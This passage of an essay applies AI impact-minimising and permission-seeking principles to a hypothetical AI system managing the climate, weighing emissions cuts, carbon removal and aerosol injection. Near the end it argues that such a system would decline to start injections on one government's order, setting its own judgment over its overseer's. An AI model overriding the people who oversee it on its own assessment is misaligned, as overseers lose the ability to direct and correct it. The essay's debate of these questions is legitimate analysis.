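A household robot can ask the owner of the vase, but a climate-control system's overseer would be difficult to identify. Contributors to the POST briefing were concerned that no dedicated, binding international framework governs even research on reflecting sunlight, although existing rules may cover particular experiments.

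Some governments have already taken positions on deploying solar geoengineering. The UK government supports research but, according to POST, opposes deployment and has no plans for it. Church (2026) reports in *Développements récents en géo-ingénierie solaire* that the Council of the European Union called in April 2026 for a moratorium on deployment, and that African ministers and a growing number of small Pacific island states favour a permanent agreement not to use the technology. Church campaigns against geoengineering and thinks the EU should go further.

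A system that asked for permission today would get several refusals, and it would be hard to say whose approval could outweigh them. Russell's principle treats refusal as the safe answer, but a refusal doesn't protect the people who will suffer from continued heat, and they also have an interest in the decision.

A system's owner might also want to approve a plan on behalf of everyone it affects. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold write that wealthy countries could probably start injections alone, and might disrupt the Indian monsoon while fixing their own climates. In *Planetary Power* (2026), Lazard argues that states and companies increasingly appear to be seeking a strategic edge from geoengineering while its governance lags behind. The Salata Institute's *Who could afford to geoengineer the planet?* (2026) reports a researcher's finding that rogue players are unlikely to take control of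 the global temperature. That is reassuring about small actors acting alone, but it doesn't settle what a system should do if its own government gives the order. An overseer who gains from a plan that harms another country is no more reliable than an owner who approves damage to a neighbour's vase.

*Towards governance of climate cooling approaches* (Centre for Future Generations, 2026) gives policymakers four scenarios set in 2036 and a guide for testing how well governance arrangements would handle a decision on aerosol injection. A designer could run an AI system through the same scenarios to find out whose permission it would accept.

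Another difficulty is that people change over time. Russell asks whether a machine should help a person as they were in 2022, as they will be in 2035, or some average of the two. Most of the people living with the outcome of a fifty-year plan may not have been old enough to answer questions about it at the start.

### How much a test could show

Complete testing may be impossible for a system that controls the climate. Church argues that nobody can test the effects of aerosol injection without using it on a large scale for a long time. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker's objection that disaster stories about AI assume people clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control without testing it. His objection is fair to many stories, but it may not apply here.

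The sizes of real experiments support her point. According to POST, small outdoor experiments release between one kilogram and one ton of material, and intermediate ones release up to 1,000 tonnes. These can show how particles behave in the air, but not what decades of injections would do to the monsoon. Church also reports that a UN Environment Programme working paper of May 2026 acknowledged strong limits on what small outdoor experiments can reveal. She objects to the paper's call for more research, which it still made despite those limits.

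Designers therefore have to rely on simulations. Schroeder de Witt and Hornigold use a climate model that takes about 15 hours of computing per simulated year, so a ten-year run takes more than six days. Because an agent needs many runs, they propose training it on a neural network that approximates the model in milliseconds, then checking its plans in the original model and others. These checks should catch plans that exploit the network's errors, but they won't reveal damage to crops or fisheries if none of the models includes them.

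### Cuts, removal and aerosols

A system that took these difficulties seriously could still compare plans. The table sets out three.

| Plan | Can people undo it? | How far does it reach? | What would the system have to ask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut emissions | Mostly, though lost livelihoods may not return | Every economy, and the warming that pollution hides | Which emissions to cut, how fast, and who pays |
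| Remove carbon dioxide | People can stop without a sudden rebound, but changes to land or seawater may last | Each site, and eventually the whole atmosphere | Which land and water to use, and what concentration to aim for |
| Inject aerosols | The particles soon fall out, but stopping suddenly is dangerous | The whole world, unevenly | Who can authorise it, which regional harms are acceptable, and who will maintain it |

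Cutting emissions is closest to leaving things alone, since it reduces a disturbance people already cause. It would also work faster than many people expect. The Washington Post's *How a little-discussed revision of climate science could help avert doom* (2022) explains that oceans and forests absorb almost half of the carbon dioxide people emit. If emissions stopped, continued absorption would lower the amount in the air and offset the warming still to come. But cuts alone would take far too long to restore the pre-industrial concentration that Russell's system has to reach.

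*Earth 2020* describes how rain, made acidic by carbon dioxide, dissolves minerals from rocks and carries them to the sea, where the carbon ends up in sediments for hundreds of thousands of years. The same minerals help regulate the acidity of seawater. A carbon removal plan that sped up this process, perhaps by grinding rock and spreading it on fields, might therefore also treat ocean acidification without affecting the oxygen supply. It would change soils and rivers, so the system would need to ask many local questions, but there are identifiable people to answer them, such as the farmers whose fields it would use.

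Aerosols look the most reversible of the three if the system considers only the particles, but the least reversible if it considers what happens when people stop adding them. They also don't remove carbon dioxide. Contributors to the POST briefing said that reflecting sunlight could never be a stand-alone solution, and some people worry that it would weaken efforts to cut emissions.

Delaying action also has irreversible effects. Links' *Triple crisis in the Anthropocene Ocean* quotes the biogeochemist Nicolas Gruber, who calls ocean warming, acidification and loss of oxygen "virtually irreversible on the human time scale". An impact measure that counts lost options should therefore penalise delay too. It can do this only if the system compares the future with something other than what would happen if it did nothing.

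### Which version of the principle helps

Taken literally, the rule that a system should leave features of unknown value unchanged can't guide a climate-control system, because every option, including doing nothing, changes some of those features. Zhang and colleagues' robot, which may not change anything until it has permission, would prove that no permitted plan exists and stop, and the oceans would continue to acidify.

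The broad rule of asking before disturbing any part of the world isn't much better. It requires the system to ask about all three plans but doesn't determine which to propose first or whose answer counts.

A comparative version is more useful. Among plans that make real progress on the task, the system would prefer those that change fewer features of unknown value and are easier to undo, and it would ask the people affected before making a change they couldn't reverse. It would immediately reject the oxygen reaction and the plan to reduce the population, provided its model included oxygen and people. It would first propose emissions cuts slow enough to limit the jump in temperature as pollution falls, and then carbon removal at sites where the local people agreed. It would recommend more measurement before anyone used aerosols, and wouldn't begin injections just because one government told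 it to.

This advice is sensible, though a good climate adviser would probably give it without Russell's principle. It also doesn't resolve the hardest part of the decision. Suppose that emissions cuts and carbon removal are too slow, and that aerosols would prevent many deaths from heat in one country but probably cause droughts in another. Deaths in either country would be irreversible. The system could estimate how many people would die in each and report how uncertain the estimates were, but it couldn't use a preference for small and reversible changes to decide which country to protect.
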